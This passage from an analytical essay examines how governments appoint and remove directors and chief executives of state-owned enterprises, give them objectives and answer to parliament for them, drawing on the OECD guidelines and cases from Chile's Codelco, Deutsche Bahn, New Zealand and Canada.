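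An instruction passed through a director also goes unrecorded. The OECD wants governments to turn broad policy aims into stated objectives for the company, rather than impose them "directly through board participation". If an official on the board simply passes on the minister's wishes, neither parliament nor the other shareholders can tell who made the decision. Board discussion becomes much less useful too, because a delegate cannot change position after hearing a good argument. Delegates may also take confidential papers back to the ministry, although the OECD holds that the state should receive only the information its shareholding entitles it to.

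The OECD expects employee directors to have the same duties as other directors and does not regard their presence as a threat to board independence. Chilean law, by contrast, treats the workers' directors at Codelco, the state copper company, as representatives of the workforce for conflict-of-interest purposes, so they must abstain on acts, contracts and negotiations that concern the workers. The Chilean rule is less tidy, but it may better reflect how directors behave when a union has put them forward.

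The duty of loyalty to the company is also hard to enforce. A director who obeys the minister can nearly always give a commercial reason for the vote, and it will rarely be possible to prove in court that this was not the real reason. Whether directors act independently therefore depends largely on whether they have anything to fear from refusing the minister.

### Removal and the end of a term

Under the annotation to Guideline II.C, the state should remove directors only for good cause, and both appointments and removals should be independent of elections and political cycles. Without this protection, a minister could get around even a careful selection process by dismissing the directors who were chosen.

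The OECD does not define good cause for removing a director. Fraud or persistent absence would clearly qualify, unlike refusing a minister's private request. Poor performance is harder to classify, because a minister who wants to remove a director can usually find a disappointing year to cite. The guidelines also list the right to "elect and remove members of the board" among the basic rights of shareholders, and the OECD asks governments to rely on ordinary company law as far as possible. In many countries, that law allows a majority shareholder to dismiss directors without giving a reason. A state that follows ordinary law there has to promise not to use this power, and the next government may not feel bound by the promise.

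A government can replace directors without dismissing them by letting their terms expire. If those terms are short and renewable, directors who want to be reappointed have a reason to please the minister. The OECD's suggestions for protecting independence include limits on continuous terms and on the number of reappointments. A single long term would remove the incentive to please the minister, but it would also keep a mediocre director in place for longer.

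### The board's power over the chief executive

Guideline VI.B gives the board the power to appoint and remove the chief executive. The OECD argues that a board without this power finds it hard to monitor management or accept responsibility for the company's performance. For example, a board might want to close a loss-making plant in the energy minister's district. If the minister appointed the chief executive, the chief executive can ignore the board and appeal to the minister. The board is then responsible for the losses but has no authority over the person who could stop them.

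The OECD allows the board to choose the chief executive in consultation with the ownership entity, or even with its agreement, but the board should keep ultimate responsibility for the selection procedure. The board should also set the chief executive's pay and plan for succession. For large commercial companies, the OECD recommends that independent experts manage the search. A nomination committee with a majority of independent directors may also help the board.

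The guidelines also contain a fallback for wholly owned companies where the state plays a decisive role in appointing the chief executive despite this recommendation. The board should still lead a competitive selection based on professional criteria, and the chief executive's term should not follow the election cycle. The fallback is realistic, since many governments will not give up the choice, but it lets a minister reject the board's preferred candidates until it proposes an acceptable one.

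National arrangements vary widely. The table draws on the OECD's 2024 survey, which relies on what governments reported about themselves.

| Country | Who chooses the chief executive | The government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, Norway | The board | None in the decision; Norway does not even consult the state as shareholder |
| New Zealand, Sweden | The board | The company informs the government but does not consult it |
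| United Kingdom | Generally the board | Ministers give views on the job description and must consent to the candidate |
| Philippines | The board, from among its own members | The President appoints the directors who can stand for the post |
| France, where the state directly holds a majority | The President, by decree, on the board's proposal | The government can also dismiss by decree |
| Canada, for nearly all parent Crown corporations | The government as shareholder | It also dismisses the chief executive and sets the pay |
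| Türkiye | The President | The President makes the decision |

The Philippine rule lets the board choose the chief executive, as Guideline VI.B recommends, but only from candidates the President has already approved. Practice can also differ from the formal rule. In Romania, boards have full discretion in theory, but the state often appoints executives directly for an "interim" period of up to six months, which it can extend. Thai boards can formally appoint and remove chief executives, but in practice they need government approval.

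### Chile's Codelco

Codelco is the world's largest copper producer, and Chile has regulated appointments to its board in unusual detail. The rules come from Ministerio de Minería's *Modifica el Estatuto Orgánico de la Corporación Nacional del Cobre de Chile* (2009), a law that also made ministers ineligible for the board. The President of Chile appoints all nine directors, but with different degrees of freedom:

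- three whom the President chooses directly
- two workers' representatives, whom the President picks from separate lists of five names, one from the copper workers' federation and one from the supervisors' associations
- four whom the President picks from shortlists of three names, one list for each seat, which the senior civil service council (Consejo de Alta Dirección Pública) proposes.

Four fifths of the council's members must approve each shortlist. The President may reject a shortlist once. The four seats come up in pairs, and the President must fill both seats of a pair at the same time. Rejecting the shortlist for one seat counts as rejecting the shortlist for the other.

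Ministers still take part before the council has a list of candidates. Servicio Civil's *Proceso de selección de Directores de la Corporación Nacional del Cobre, CODELCO* (2020) describes a round in which the council hired the search firm Kingsley Gate. To refine the profile, it met Codelco's chair, the mining minister, the finance ministry's chief adviser and the outgoing directors. Servicio Civil's *Proceso de selección de Directores/as de la Corporación Nacional del Cobre, CODELCO* (2022) scheduled the next round's meeting with the chair and the under-secretaries of finance and mining for 8 November 2022, the same day the council was to approve the profile. These meetings are not improper, since an owner should have a say in what skills its company needs, but they let ministers give their views at the stage where influence is hardest to detect.

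The law requires all directors except employees in the workers' seats to have a professional degree and at least five years' experience as a director, senior manager or high-ranking public official. Every director needs a clean commercial and tax record. Members of Congress, ministers, under-secretaries, party officers, mayors, officials of the finance and mining ministries and anyone who supervises Codelco are ineligible while they hold those positions. The only cooling-off period is a six-month wait for candidates in local and parliamentary elections where Codelco operates. A mining minister could therefore resign and join the board soon afterwards, which Guideline VI.E is meant to prevent.

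Directors serve staggered, renewable four-year terms, and nobody can dismiss the whole board at once. A director can lose a seat early only for reasons listed in the law, which include resignation, legal incapacity, disqualification, four unexcused absences from ordinary meetings in a year, dishonest declarations, and taking part in decisions in which the director or a close relative has a financial interest. The President needs the agreement of the Santiago Court of Appeals to remove a shortlisted director or a workers' representative on one of these grounds. Four directors acting together can also bring a case. The President can remove the three direct appointees without the court's agreement, but must still give one of the listed grounds.

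This is much stronger than a general promise of "good cause", with one large exception. The President can remove any director, without going to the court first, for voting for a decision that seriously breaches the company's rules "and/or" causes it significant damage. The President has to give reasons, but mining companies often make expensive investments that go wrong, and a hostile president could argue that voting for one was enough to justify removal.

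The three direct appointees are a minority, but they can win votes with little help. Seven directors make a quorum, a majority of those present decides, and the chair breaks ties. The President chooses one of the directors as chair. If the chair is a direct appointee, the three need only one more vote at a meeting of seven or eight and two more at a full meeting. To balance this, the four shortlisted directors make up the directors' committee, which has the powers that Chilean law gives such committees in listed companies.

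#### The change of leadership in 2026

The law ties the three direct appointments closely to elections. The first three appointees' terms ended on 11 May 2010, two months after a new president took office, and presidents and directors both serve four years. Each new president can therefore choose three directors and a chair soon after taking office.

President José Antonio Kast appointed the economist Bernardo Fontaine as a director and chair of Codelco, Chile's state copper company, by a decree of 12 May 2026 (Diario Oficial, *Designa Director y Presidente de la Corporación Nacional del Cobre de Chile*, 2026). The appointment took effect on 27 May, the day after Máximo Pacheco's term ended. The government also replaced two other directors, as *Chile taps new chair for leading copper producer Codelco* reported. Fontaine led a first meeting on 28 May, and Codelco (2026) listed a fourth new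 director, who represented the copper workers' federation. On 3 June, Codelco announced that the chief executive, Rubén Alvarado, had resigned and that the board had appointed Jorge Gómez in his place at an extraordinary session.

Six days is very little time for a board to run a competitive search. In May, La Tercera (2026), a Chilean newspaper, had cited unnamed sources who said Fontaine had been meeting people in the mining industry since March and seemed to have a replacement lined up, subject to the board's approval. If the sources were right, most of the selection happened before Fontaine joined the board. The board then made the formal decision, as the law and Guideline VI.B require.

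The change of chief executive also has a commercial explanation. Reuters (2026) reported that Codelco was dealing with a scandal over inflated production figures, and Gómez had run Collahuasi, one of the world's largest copper mines, since 2012. A private owner might have acted just as fast. Another Reuters report, *Chile's Codelco to name Jorge Gomez as new CEO, sources say*, described the move as part of Kast's reshaping of the company, which could also be true.

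The safeguards still limited the President. Kast had appointed four of the nine directors by the time of the vote, one of them from a union list, so at a full meeting at least one director from an earlier presidency had to agree. The four shortlisted directors stayed. Two of their seats come up in 2027, as does the workers' seat for which the supervisors' associations propose names. The other two shortlisted seats, covered by a June 2025 decree (Diario Oficial, 2025), come up in 2029. If nobody leaves early, Kast will have chosen seven of the nine directors by the middle of 2027, about fourteen months after taking office. Staggered terms slow a president down, and the later choices have to come from lists that others draw up, but a president can still choose most of the board within one term.

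### Norway, Finland, New Zealand and India

The governments of Norway, Finland and New Zealand stay out of the choice of chief executive but keep considerable freedom over directors. In Norway, ministries vote the state's shares at the general meeting, which elects directors. In New Zealand, the shareholding ministers appoint the directors of state-owned enterprises under a 1986 act. The OECD nevertheless judged that all three countries fully followed good practice on board nominations for their economically significant companies, while Chile did so only for some. Codelco's elaborate statute covers only that company, and the OECD evidently does not think that a good process requires a binding shortlist.

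The rules on who may serve also differ. In Norway, the OECD lists former politicians as eligible, but not elected politicians, political officials or career civil servants. New Zealand allows political officials from ministries and career civil servants to serve. Finland may have no explicit ban on elected politicians or ministerial officials, but it does not typically appoint them, and its administrative law keeps civil servants off boards where their duties would conflict. Finland is also the only one of the three whose definition of independence met the OECD's older benchmark for all state companies. This may make Norway and New Zealand look worse than they are, since countries that missed the benchmark tended to miss it because they had no term limits.

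A minister in these countries cannot choose the chief executive but can, in time, replace the directors who do. The arrangement works if ministers don't replace directors to get the chief executive they want. Ministers refrain mostly because of convention and the political damage they would suffer for breaking it. That damage may be serious in Norway, where the constitution makes ministers answerable to parliament for the state's shares. A country that copied Norway's rules without its conventions would have less protection than Chile's written rules provide.

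In India, a central government body called the Public Enterprises Selection Board interviews candidates for full-time board posts in the government's companies, including the chair and managing director, and recommends names. The Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, led by the prime minister, makes the final decision. A specialised panel can compare candidates across many companies and makes it harder to appoint a plainly unqualified person, but it takes the choice of chief executive away from the company's own board. The arrangement falls short of Guideline VI.B and meets only part of the fallback, under which the board should lead the selection even if the state makes the decision.

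### How much a shortlist constrains a politician

In Chile and India, a politician still makes the final choice from the shortlist. If the list contains one loyal candidate, the politician can pick that person and claim the process was based on merit.

How often this will happen depends on who is on the list. Suppose a fifth of all qualified candidates are loyal to the president, and an impartial council draws up lists of three without regard to loyalty. The chance that a list includes at least one loyalist is then about 49 percent. A president who had to pick one person from each of four such lists could fill all four seats with loyalists only about 6 percent of the time, whereas a president who chose freely could always do so. The president would also have to choose from people who met the council's standard.

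The protection weakens quickly if these assumptions change. If the president can reject a list and ask for another, the chance of finding a loyalist for a single seat rises from 49 to 74 percent. Chile's limit of one rejection therefore matters, as does the rule that a president has to give up two lists at once. If the government has packed the council so that three fifths of the names it considers are loyalists, 94 percent of lists will contain at least one. The independence of a shortlist therefore depends on the people who write it and the profile they work from.

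Easy dismissal is a more serious weakness, but a shortlist helps here too. When a shortlisted director leaves Codelco's board early, the President has to choose a replacement for the rest of the term from a new shortlist, so firing a stubborn director may bring in another stubborn one. The threat of dismissal would put much more pressure on directors if a minister could choose the successor freely.

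Governments could go further and let an independent commission make the appointments, or require a second office to approve them, as Singapore's President does for Temasek. The OECD asks for neither. It wants the state to take an active part in nominations, partly because someone has to answer to the public when a board fails, and voters cannot remove a commission. An elected government may also legitimately change a company's direction. Under the guidelines, it should do this by openly revising the company's objectives and leaving the directors in place to carry them out, though governments often find it quicker to replace the directors. In *Boards of Directors of State-Owned Enterprises*, an earlier review of practice in more than 30 economies, the OECD concluded that efforts to professionalise boards and shield them from ad hoc intervention had generally worked but were still incomplete.

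At Codelco, the timing of directors' terms mattered more than the shortlists. Kast could replace the chair and two other directors without dismissing anyone or rejecting a list, because their terms ended eleven weeks after his inauguration. If Chile moved the three direct appointments to the middle of the presidential term, a new president would have to work with the existing chair for about two years. Directors would then leave at times unconnected with elections, as the annotation to Guideline II.C recommends.

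## What ministers may tell a company to do, and how they answer for it

A board that ministers cannot easily dismiss still needs to know what its owner wants. Under Guideline II.B, the state should define its expectations clearly, leave the company free to decide how to meet them, and stay out of management. It should change those expectations openly, and only after "a fundamental change of mission". Under Guideline II.C, the state should respect the board's independence and have a settled way of communicating with it, usually through the chair.

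### Objectives and operations

Guideline II.F.3 lists what the ownership entity should decide: broad mandates, financial targets, the company's mix of debt and equity, its tolerance for risk, and its sustainability goals. A mandate is a short document, sometimes part of a law, that describes the company's main activities and long-term aims. The ownership entity adds more specific targets, such as a rate of return or a dividend policy, and checks the results. Some governments put all this in a letter of expectations or a performance contract.

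Under the OECD guidelines, a minister may tell a state railway to earn 5 percent on its capital and to be able to survive a bad year without public money, but may not choose its timetable, train manufacturer or head of personnel. The OECD gives hiring as its example of an operational decision that the state should leave to the company, probably because politicians can easily use jobs to reward supporters.

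The OECD wants the state to rank its priorities and explain how the company should handle the trade-offs, because a list of aims alone leaves the conflicts between them unresolved. If ministers ask the railway for higher returns, lower fares and no job losses, its managers can defend almost any decision as serving one of the three.

Objectives and operational instructions can overlap. For a railway, a punctuality target of 90 percent is an objective, while an order to add five minutes to every journey is an operational instruction. But a minister who also sets targets for fares, staffing and the frequency of trains at each station may leave the railway with only one possible timetable. The guidelines call for "broad" mandates but offer no test for when a set of targets has become too detailed.

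If private investors own part of a company, the state generally cannot impose a mandate on it and has to express its wishes as any large shareholder would.

Taken literally, the rule on changing objectives would stop a new government from telling the railway to give freight priority over passengers, because that would not change the company's mission. The annotation is less strict. Under it, the state may modify objectives as circumstances change, provided that it does so transparently and not too often. The OECD also suggests that reviews of the overall ownership policy could follow the electoral cycle. A reasonable reading is that a new government may reorder a company's priorities once, in public and after a review, but should not reorder them again in response to press criticism.

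Public policy objectives should also relate to the company's main business, which would stop a minister from asking the power company to rescue a football club. In a crisis, however, the OECD accepts that ad hoc intervention may be necessary, for example to provide emergency support, but wants governments to plan from the start how they will review and end it.

### Keeping instructions on the record

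Several rules in the annotation to Guideline II.C make it harder to give instructions in private. The ownership entity should normally deal with the company through the chair. If officials can telephone any manager, they can keep calling until they find one who agrees with them, and the chief executive no longer knows who is giving orders. But under this rule a minister has to win over only the chair, who can present the minister's wishes to the board as the chair's own ideas. The OECD partly addresses this by asking the state to share its public policy objectives with the entire board and to publish them, taking commercial confidentiality into account. If the company has other shareholders, their general meeting should approve any such objectives that are not already public.

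Ministers and the company should both be able to rely on accurate records of their dealings. The guidelines do not specify who should keep the records or whether outsiders may read them. Even so, a minister may hesitate to make an improper request if the chair is likely to write it down.

The state should also publish a list of the areas and types of decision in which the ownership entity can give instructions. This may be the most useful of the supporting rules, because the board can then treat any request the list doesn't cover as a suggestion. Without a list, a chair who receives a request has to work out whether the minister has the power to make it, and may find it safer to assume so.

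A company should be able to seek advice or make a report when officials overstep their role or appear to act irregularly. The OECD refers to "established reporting channels" but doesn't say who should receive the reports. Reporting to the ministry that made the request is close to useless, and an audit office or anti-corruption agency would be a better choice. Even then, directors whom the minister can dismiss will hesitate to report.

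### Three national regimes

New Zealand's law comes closest to Guideline II.B, and it predates the first edition of the guidelines by nineteen years. Under the *State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986*, the board makes all decisions about operations in accordance with a statement of corporate intent. The board drafts this statement every year and sends it to the two shareholding ministers, the finance minister and the minister responsible for the company. The statement covers three years and includes the company's objectives, the nature and scope of its activities, performance targets and dividend principles.

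If the ministers cannot agree with the board, they can direct it by written notice to add or remove provisions on eight listed subjects. They can also set the dividend. They must consult the board first, and the responsible minister must lay a copy of the notice before the House of Representatives within 12 sitting days. The list is roughly what the OECD asks governments to publish. It is broader than it looks, since a minister could argue that running trains to a particular town belongs to the "nature and scope" of a railway's activities. But when the government wants the company to provide goods or services to anyone, the act separately requires it to make an agreement with the company and pay all or part of the price.

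Te Ara's *State-owned Enterprises Act*, an entry in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, quotes a speaker from one of the enterprises as saying that the government's direct powers are "rarely if ever used". This could mean that the yearly negotiation over the statement settles most disagreements, or that boards give way before ministers send a notice, in which case the House would receive no notice.

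New Zealand law also sets in advance how far each type of public body outside this regime must follow ministers' directions. The Crown Entities Act 2004 (New Zealand Legislation, 2018) allows ministers to direct Crown agents to give effect to government policy, but to direct autonomous Crown entities only to have regard to it. Ministers cannot direct independent Crown entities or Crown entity companies on government policy unless another act allows it.

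Canada's *Financial Administration Act* (1985) gives the government a much broader power. The Governor in Council, in practice the federal cabinet, may give a parent Crown corporation a directive on any subject if it believes that this is in the public interest. The minister must first consult the board about the directive's content and effect, and must then lay a copy before each House of Parliament within that House's next fifteen sitting days. The corporation must report back once it has carried out the directive.

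The act also deals with a problem that the guidelines leave open. Directors owe their loyalty to the company, so an order to lose money would seem to force them either to disobey the government or to fail in their duty. Canadian law deems compliance with a directive to be in the corporation's best interests, and directors are not accountable for the consequences if they implement it promptly and with proper care. This rightly puts the responsibility on the cabinet, but it also gives directors less reason to fight a bad directive.

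These provisions do not stop the cabinet from intervening in operations. Another section lets it order a corporation to get approval for its collective bargaining position from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee for public spending, and an official may sit in on the talks. That section applies even to the Bank of Canada and the national broadcaster, which are exempt from ordinary directives. Ministers may also have less need for formal directives because most directors hold office "during pleasure", meaning they can be removed at any time, according to an earlier consolidation by Department of Justice Canada.

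In Germany, what ministers may tell a company to do depends on its legal form. The management board of an *Aktiengesellschaft* (AG), or stock corporation, runs the company "on its own responsibility", in juris's English translation of the law, so even a sole shareholder cannot simply order it to keep a railway line open. The owner has influence through the supervisory board, which appoints the managers for up to five years and can place some limits on their authority. The managers of a *Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung* (GmbH), or limited liability company, have less independence. Under § 37 of the GmbH law, as given in Rolf, they must observe restrictions that the shareholders impose by resolution, unless the company's articles provide otherwise. These restrictions do not affect outsiders, so if the state told a GmbH not to sell a station and the managers sold it anyway, the buyer could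 normally keep it.

An AG can lose its autonomy by signing a control agreement, because section 308 of the *Stock Corporation Act* lets the controlling enterprise give directions to the AG's managers. Unless the agreement rules this out, these directions may harm the company if they serve the interests of the controlling enterprise or its group.

| Type of company | Who can instruct it | Subjects | What parliament receives |
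|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand state enterprise | The two shareholding ministers | Listed parts of the statement of corporate intent, and the dividend | A copy of the notice within 12 sitting days |
| Canadian parent Crown corporation | The cabinet, on a minister's recommendation | Anything the cabinet considers to be in the public interest | A copy within the first fifteen sitting days |
| German AG | Nobody, on day-to-day management, unless there is a control agreement | None | Nothing under company law |
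| German GmbH | The shareholders, by resolution | In principle any management decision, unless the articles provide otherwise | Nothing under company law |

A company's legal form does not settle how much influence the government has over it in practice. Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway, is an AG (a stock corporation) with the federal government as its only shareholder. In September 2025 the transport ministry (BMV) published its *Agenda für zufriedene Kunden auf der Schiene*, which sets five binding goals for the railway, with reliability first. It calls for at least 70 percent of long-distance trains to run on time by the end of 2029, compared with about 60 percent in August 2025, and for the core business to make an operating profit by the end of 2028. The ministry describes its role as setting goals and the framework, and leaves operations to the company.

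So far this is close to what the guidelines recommend. But the same agenda cuts the management boards of the railway and its network subsidiary, DB InfraGO, from eight members to no more than six, and it includes programmes for cleaner stations and more comfortable trains. Station cleaning seems too specific for a broad mandate. DB InfraGO's *Geschäftsplan 2025* presents the subsidiary's strategy as a plan for implementing the agenda, even though the subsidiary's managers also have the legal autonomy of an AG. The ministry has little need of a right to give orders, because it is providing about €100 billion for the railways by 2029 and is reorganising the supervisory boards.

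### A railway line that loses money

Imagine a state railway that would earn €40 million a year if it closed a branch line. The line carries 400,000 passengers a year at an average fare of €10, which brings in €4 million. Some of these passengers change to main-line trains and add €1 million to profits there. Closing the line would save €12 million a year in staff, trains, maintenance and capital costs. The line therefore costs the railway a net €7 million a year. An election is coming, and the transport minister wants the trains to keep running.

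The minister could phone the chair and mention that this would be a bad time to close the line. The minister has not given an order, but the chair understands, and the board drops the closure from its agenda. The railway's profit falls to €33 million. If it pays half of its profit to the state as a dividend, the treasury receives €3.5 million less and the railway has €3.5 million less to invest. Parliament sees only a slightly smaller dividend, which could have many explanations.

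The call also makes it harder to hold the managers to account. Suppose the profit is only €25 million. The managers can blame the branch line for the whole €15 million shortfall, although it caused less than half of it. The ownership entity cannot easily dispute this, because officially nobody asked for the line to stay open. And nobody has checked whether buses could do the same job for less.

The minister could instead propose a public service obligation. The railway asks for €7 million a year. An independent reviewer finds that an efficient operator could run the same trains for €11 million instead of €12 million, which reduces the net cost to €6 million. The OECD wants compensation to cover efficiently incurred costs, including the cost of capital, so that the state does not pay for waste. The government and the railway sign a four-year contract for six trains a day in each direction.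 The railway keeps separate accounts for the line, and the government includes €6 million a year in the transport budget.

Members of parliament can now work out that each journey costs taxpayers €15 on top of the passenger's €10 fare. One of them may point out that buses would need a subsidy of only €2 million, and the minister may reply that buses would take twice as long. Parliament may well keep the trains. The railway earns €39 million, or the full €40 million if it removes the waste, and its managers can no longer use the line as an excuse.

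As with the remote islands in the power company example, the payment has to match the net cost. If the government paid €9 million, the railway could use the extra €3 million to undercut a private coach company on another route. If it paid only €3 million, half of the hidden subsidy would return. The railway has a reason to exaggerate the cost, and could do so by charging the branch line an extra €2 million for the stations, signalling and head office it shares with the rest of the network. The OECD recommends separate accounts or even a separate company for such services, but accepts that full separation is sometimes impossible or inefficient.

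Many governments are probably less well informed than the one in this example. In the OECD's 2024 survey, 74 percent of jurisdictions reported adequately compensating their commercial SOEs for public service obligations. Only 45 percent required all or most SOEs to separate these services from the rest of their business, at least in their accounts, and 21 percent did not require separation at all. Without separation, it is difficult to know what a service costs, and therefore whether the payment for it is adequate.

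The three national regimes would treat the minister's request differently. In New Zealand, the government would have to make an agreement with the railway and pay at least part of the price. The Canadian cabinet could issue a directive to keep the line open. Parliament would see the directive, but the directive provisions do not require the cabinet to pay. In Germany, if the railway were an AG, the minister would need a contract or would have to persuade the managers. If it were a wholly owned GmbH, the state could require the service by shareholder resolution and leave the company to bear the loss, which is lawful but contrary to the guidelines.

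### Reporting to the legislature

Under Guideline II.E, the ownership entity should answer, directly or indirectly, to bodies that represent the public. It should also publish an annual aggregate report on all the state's companies, covering their finances, their governance and how far they achieved their public policy objectives. A member of parliament can then see that one port earns half as much as another, which would be hard to spot in forty separate company reports. In 2024 the OECD found that 64 percent of jurisdictions produced an aggregate report, but only 37 percent of those reports included the full range of financial and other information. So at most about a quarter of all jurisdictions gave their legislatures the kind of report the guidelines describe.

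A company's report is more useful if readers can compare it with what the company promised earlier. A New Zealand state enterprise has to report every year on its performance against its statement of corporate intent, and the minister lays this report and a shorter half-yearly one before the House. In Canada, a Crown corporation's annual report "stands permanently referred" to a parliamentary committee, according to Department of Justice Canada, so the committee always has grounds to examine the company. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says the minister also tables a summary of the corporate plan in Parliament within 30 sitting days after the cabinet has approved the plan, so members can criticise the objectives but have no formal chance to shape them.

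Auditors can check what ministers and companies report. The OECD wants SOEs to have an independent external audit even if a state audit office also examines them. It also wants the ownership entity to act on the audit office's findings. In New Zealand, the Auditor-General audits every state enterprise and its subsidiaries. State auditors can also examine the owner, which helps because a company's accounts will not show that a minister failed to set goals.

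Auditors can't make anyone act on their findings. In January 2019 the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, warned that the government was too passive as the owner of Deutsche Bahn. A parliamentary committee told the transport ministry in May 2021 to strengthen its oversight, and the ministry announced a new steering group in June 2022. Four years after its warning, the Bundesrechnungshof concluded in its *Bericht nach § 99 BHO zur Dauerkrise der Deutschen Bahn AG* (2023) that the railway's condition had worsened and that the steering group would not be enough.

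Some information is too sensitive to publish, such as the price a state railway plans to bid for a contract. The OECD suggests discussing it in confidential or closed hearings. Legislators can then ask about the bid without helping the railway's competitors, but they cannot tell voters what they heard, so closed hearings work best as an addition to public ones. Governments can also keep too much secret. In Canada, the ordinary rules on directives and accountability to Parliament do not apply to Crown corporations that the federal police or the intelligence services set up with a minister's written authorisation. Secrecy would be an even bigger problem for an AGI project with military uses.

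The OECD limits prior approval by the legislature to major matters, in keeping with the same division between objectives and operations. If parliament had to approve every branch line closure, members would trade votes to save each other's lines. New Zealand requires approval for a decision better suited to parliament. A state enterprise there can sell equity bonds, which are non-voting securities that the law treats much like shares, only if the House passes a resolution authorising them.

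### Does insulation weaken democratic control?

One objection to the guidelines is that they take real choices away from elected politicians and give them to people who are not clearly accountable to anyone. When a train is late, passengers tend to blame the minister, whom they can vote out, and many would find it strange that a board they have never heard of has more say over the trains. A town that loses its branch line sees the closure as a political decision, even if it is a commercial one for the railway.

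The railway example suggests a partial answer. Under the guidelines, the minister can still save the line but has to ask for the money in public, which makes the cost visible. A private telephone call is a poor form of democratic control because voters cannot reward or punish a minister for a decision if they do not know who made it.

This answer works less well for decisions that no contract covers. For example, a railway with twenty new trains has to decide whether business travellers or commuters get them. The choice does not change the company's mission and may not create a public service obligation, but it affects many people, and reasonable citizens will disagree about it. The OECD lists citizens' disagreement about the government's objectives as one reason state ownership is difficult. Directors have no special authority to settle such a disagreement. A government can settle it by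 revising the company's published priorities, but some decisions will be final before it has finished.

Insulation also gives ministers a way to avoid questions. A minister challenged in parliament can say that the matter is operational and up to the board. The New Zealand act makes this fairly easy, since shareholding ministers are responsible to the House for the functions given to them by the act and the company's rules, and these don't include operational work such as running trains. In Canada, each Crown corporation is accountable to Parliament, through its minister, "for the conduct of its affairs". This makes it harder for the minister to refuse to answer, but a minister who has to answer for all of a company's affairs will also want to control them.

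Deutsche Bahn shows that a government can keep its powers over a company and still lose control of it. By 2023 the railway had more than €30 billion of net debt, which had grown by about €5 million a day since 2016, and more than a third of its long-distance trains in 2022 had been late. For years it had earned over half of its revenue outside the German rail business. The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, partly blamed the government, which had never decided what kind of railway it wanted, how much of it, or at what cost. The company used this lack of direction to keep expanding abroad. The government did not dispute the facts, although it judged some of them differently.

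The managers' legal autonomy may have made it easier for ministers to stay passive. But the auditors wanted the government to set clear goals and use the influence it already had, as Guideline II.B expects of an owner. They did not ask for it to have the right to run the trains. The 2025 agenda finally gives voters some figures for judging both the railway and the ministry. But the deadline for the 70 percent punctuality target is the end of 2029, several months after the next regular federal election, so the minister who set it may never have to answer for missing it.

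## How closely countries follow the guidelines

The guidelines are not binding, so their effect depends on what governments choose to do. The OECD published its latest survey of national practice on 21 October 2026. It compares 58 economies on ownership, boards, disclosure, sustainability and integrity, and includes the first analysis of a new OECD dataset on SOEs worldwide. The 2024 edition shows in detail how far countries complied between 2022 and 2024, when the OECD collected the data, though some will have changed their rules since.

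### Compliance in 2024

Countries were most likely to follow the rules that limited ministers' power least. The OECD found that 93 percent of jurisdictions set out the duties of boards in law, which takes no power away from anyone. In 67 percent, boards had full autonomy to decide the company's strategy within the government's objectives. In another 20 percent, the shareholder had to approve the strategy, so a minister could block it. Boards appointed and dismissed the chief executive in 60 percent of jurisdictions, and elsewhere a line ministry or the head of government's office tended to decide. Only 31 percent required a minimum number of independent directors.

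Only two of 41 jurisdictions, Finland and Greece, had a definition of independence that met the OECD's benchmark for all their state companies. Eight more, including Germany and the United Kingdom, met it for some of their companies. Another 26 had a different definition, often one with no limit on how long a director could serve, but their boards may still be quite independent in practice. The gap is more serious in the five countries with neither a definition nor a practice to ensure independence (Canada, Czechia, Luxembourg, the Slovak Republic and Türkiye), because their governments can call anyone independent.

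Twelve of 48 jurisdictions did not ban elected politicians from the boards of state-owned companies. They include Denmark, Germany and Sweden as well as Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, so the lack of a ban is weak evidence that politicians run the companies. The OECD cautions that politicians may not be appointed in practice, even where the rules allow it.

The figure also leaves out unelected people in political jobs. In the OECD's country table, 21 jurisdictions let politically appointed ministry officials serve on boards. Adding the countries that admit elected politicians brings the total to 23, or nearly half. Argentina is not among the 12, but it reported in a separate OECD questionnaire that sitting politicians from the executive branch may serve. It bars only members of the legislature, even though a minister usually has far more power over a company than a backbencher does.

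The rules in 23 of 42 jurisdictions allow a director to be dismissed for giving in to undue outside influence. But the minister who exerted that influence will often be the person with the power to dismiss the director.

In its key messages, the OECD reported that 53 percent of jurisdictions (29 of 55) followed a "centralised model" of ownership, up from 41 percent in 2021, but this category is broader than its name suggests. Only six jurisdictions (Israel, Italy, Korea, Peru, Slovenia and Sweden) had a single body whose only role was to be the owner. Another 11 centralised a significant part of their portfolio and left the rest with various ministries. The other 12 had only a co-ordinating body, while the ministries kept their formal rights over the companies. Adding these 12 to the 15 countries with dispersed ownership, individual ministries held the shares in 27 of the 55 jurisdictions.

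Twenty-six of 49 jurisdictions had an overarching policy explaining why the state owns companies, and only nine reported reviewing and updating it regularly. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were among those without one. New Zealand's 1986 act serves some of the same purposes, so the lack of a policy does not always mean the government is careless as an owner.

On competition, 80 percent of jurisdictions gave SOEs and private firms similar regulatory treatment. Yet 74 percent gave SOEs preferential access to finance, including explicit or implicit state guarantees on commercial debt, and a third gave some SOEs special tax treatment. A regulator can apply the same licence rules to a state power company and its private rival, while banks charge the state company less interest because they expect the treasury to repay its loans if it cannot. On €1 billion of debt, an interest rate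 one percentage point lower saves the state company €10 million a year.

### The benchmarking exercise of 2022–23

Besides asking countries about their rules, the OECD and the European Commission rated 40 of them against good practice. Each country received one of four ratings on each subject:

- Category 1: the country follows good practice in all economically significant SOEs that the central government owns.
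- Category 2: it does so only in listed companies or in a selected portfolio.
- Category 3: it departs from good practice in a material way.
- Category 4: it has no such practice.

The table counts the countries in each category for six of the ten subjects.

| Subject | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board structure | 34 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chair as the state's main contact | 16 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
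| Board nominations | 15 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Definition of objectives | 11 | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Minimum number of independent directors | 3 | 18 | 13 | 6 |
| Evaluation of the board's performance (Norway not rated) | 0 | 4 | 25 | 10 |

Countries can easily follow the guidelines on board structure, which accept both single boards and two-tier systems. Board evaluation is much harder, and no country received the top rating for it. This weakens the appointment process from the start, because an owner that does not know what its board lacks will struggle to write an accurate profile for the next director.

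The 15 countries in the top category for board nominations include Finland, Norway, Sweden and New Zealand. Poland is also in this category, although new governments there have replaced many directors of state companies. The 12 countries in Category 3 include Australia, Belgium, Canada, Türkiye and Ukraine, so a rich, stable democracy can evidently let ministers choose directors largely as they like. Canada's rating is unsurprising because most directors of its Crown corporations serve at the government's pleasure.

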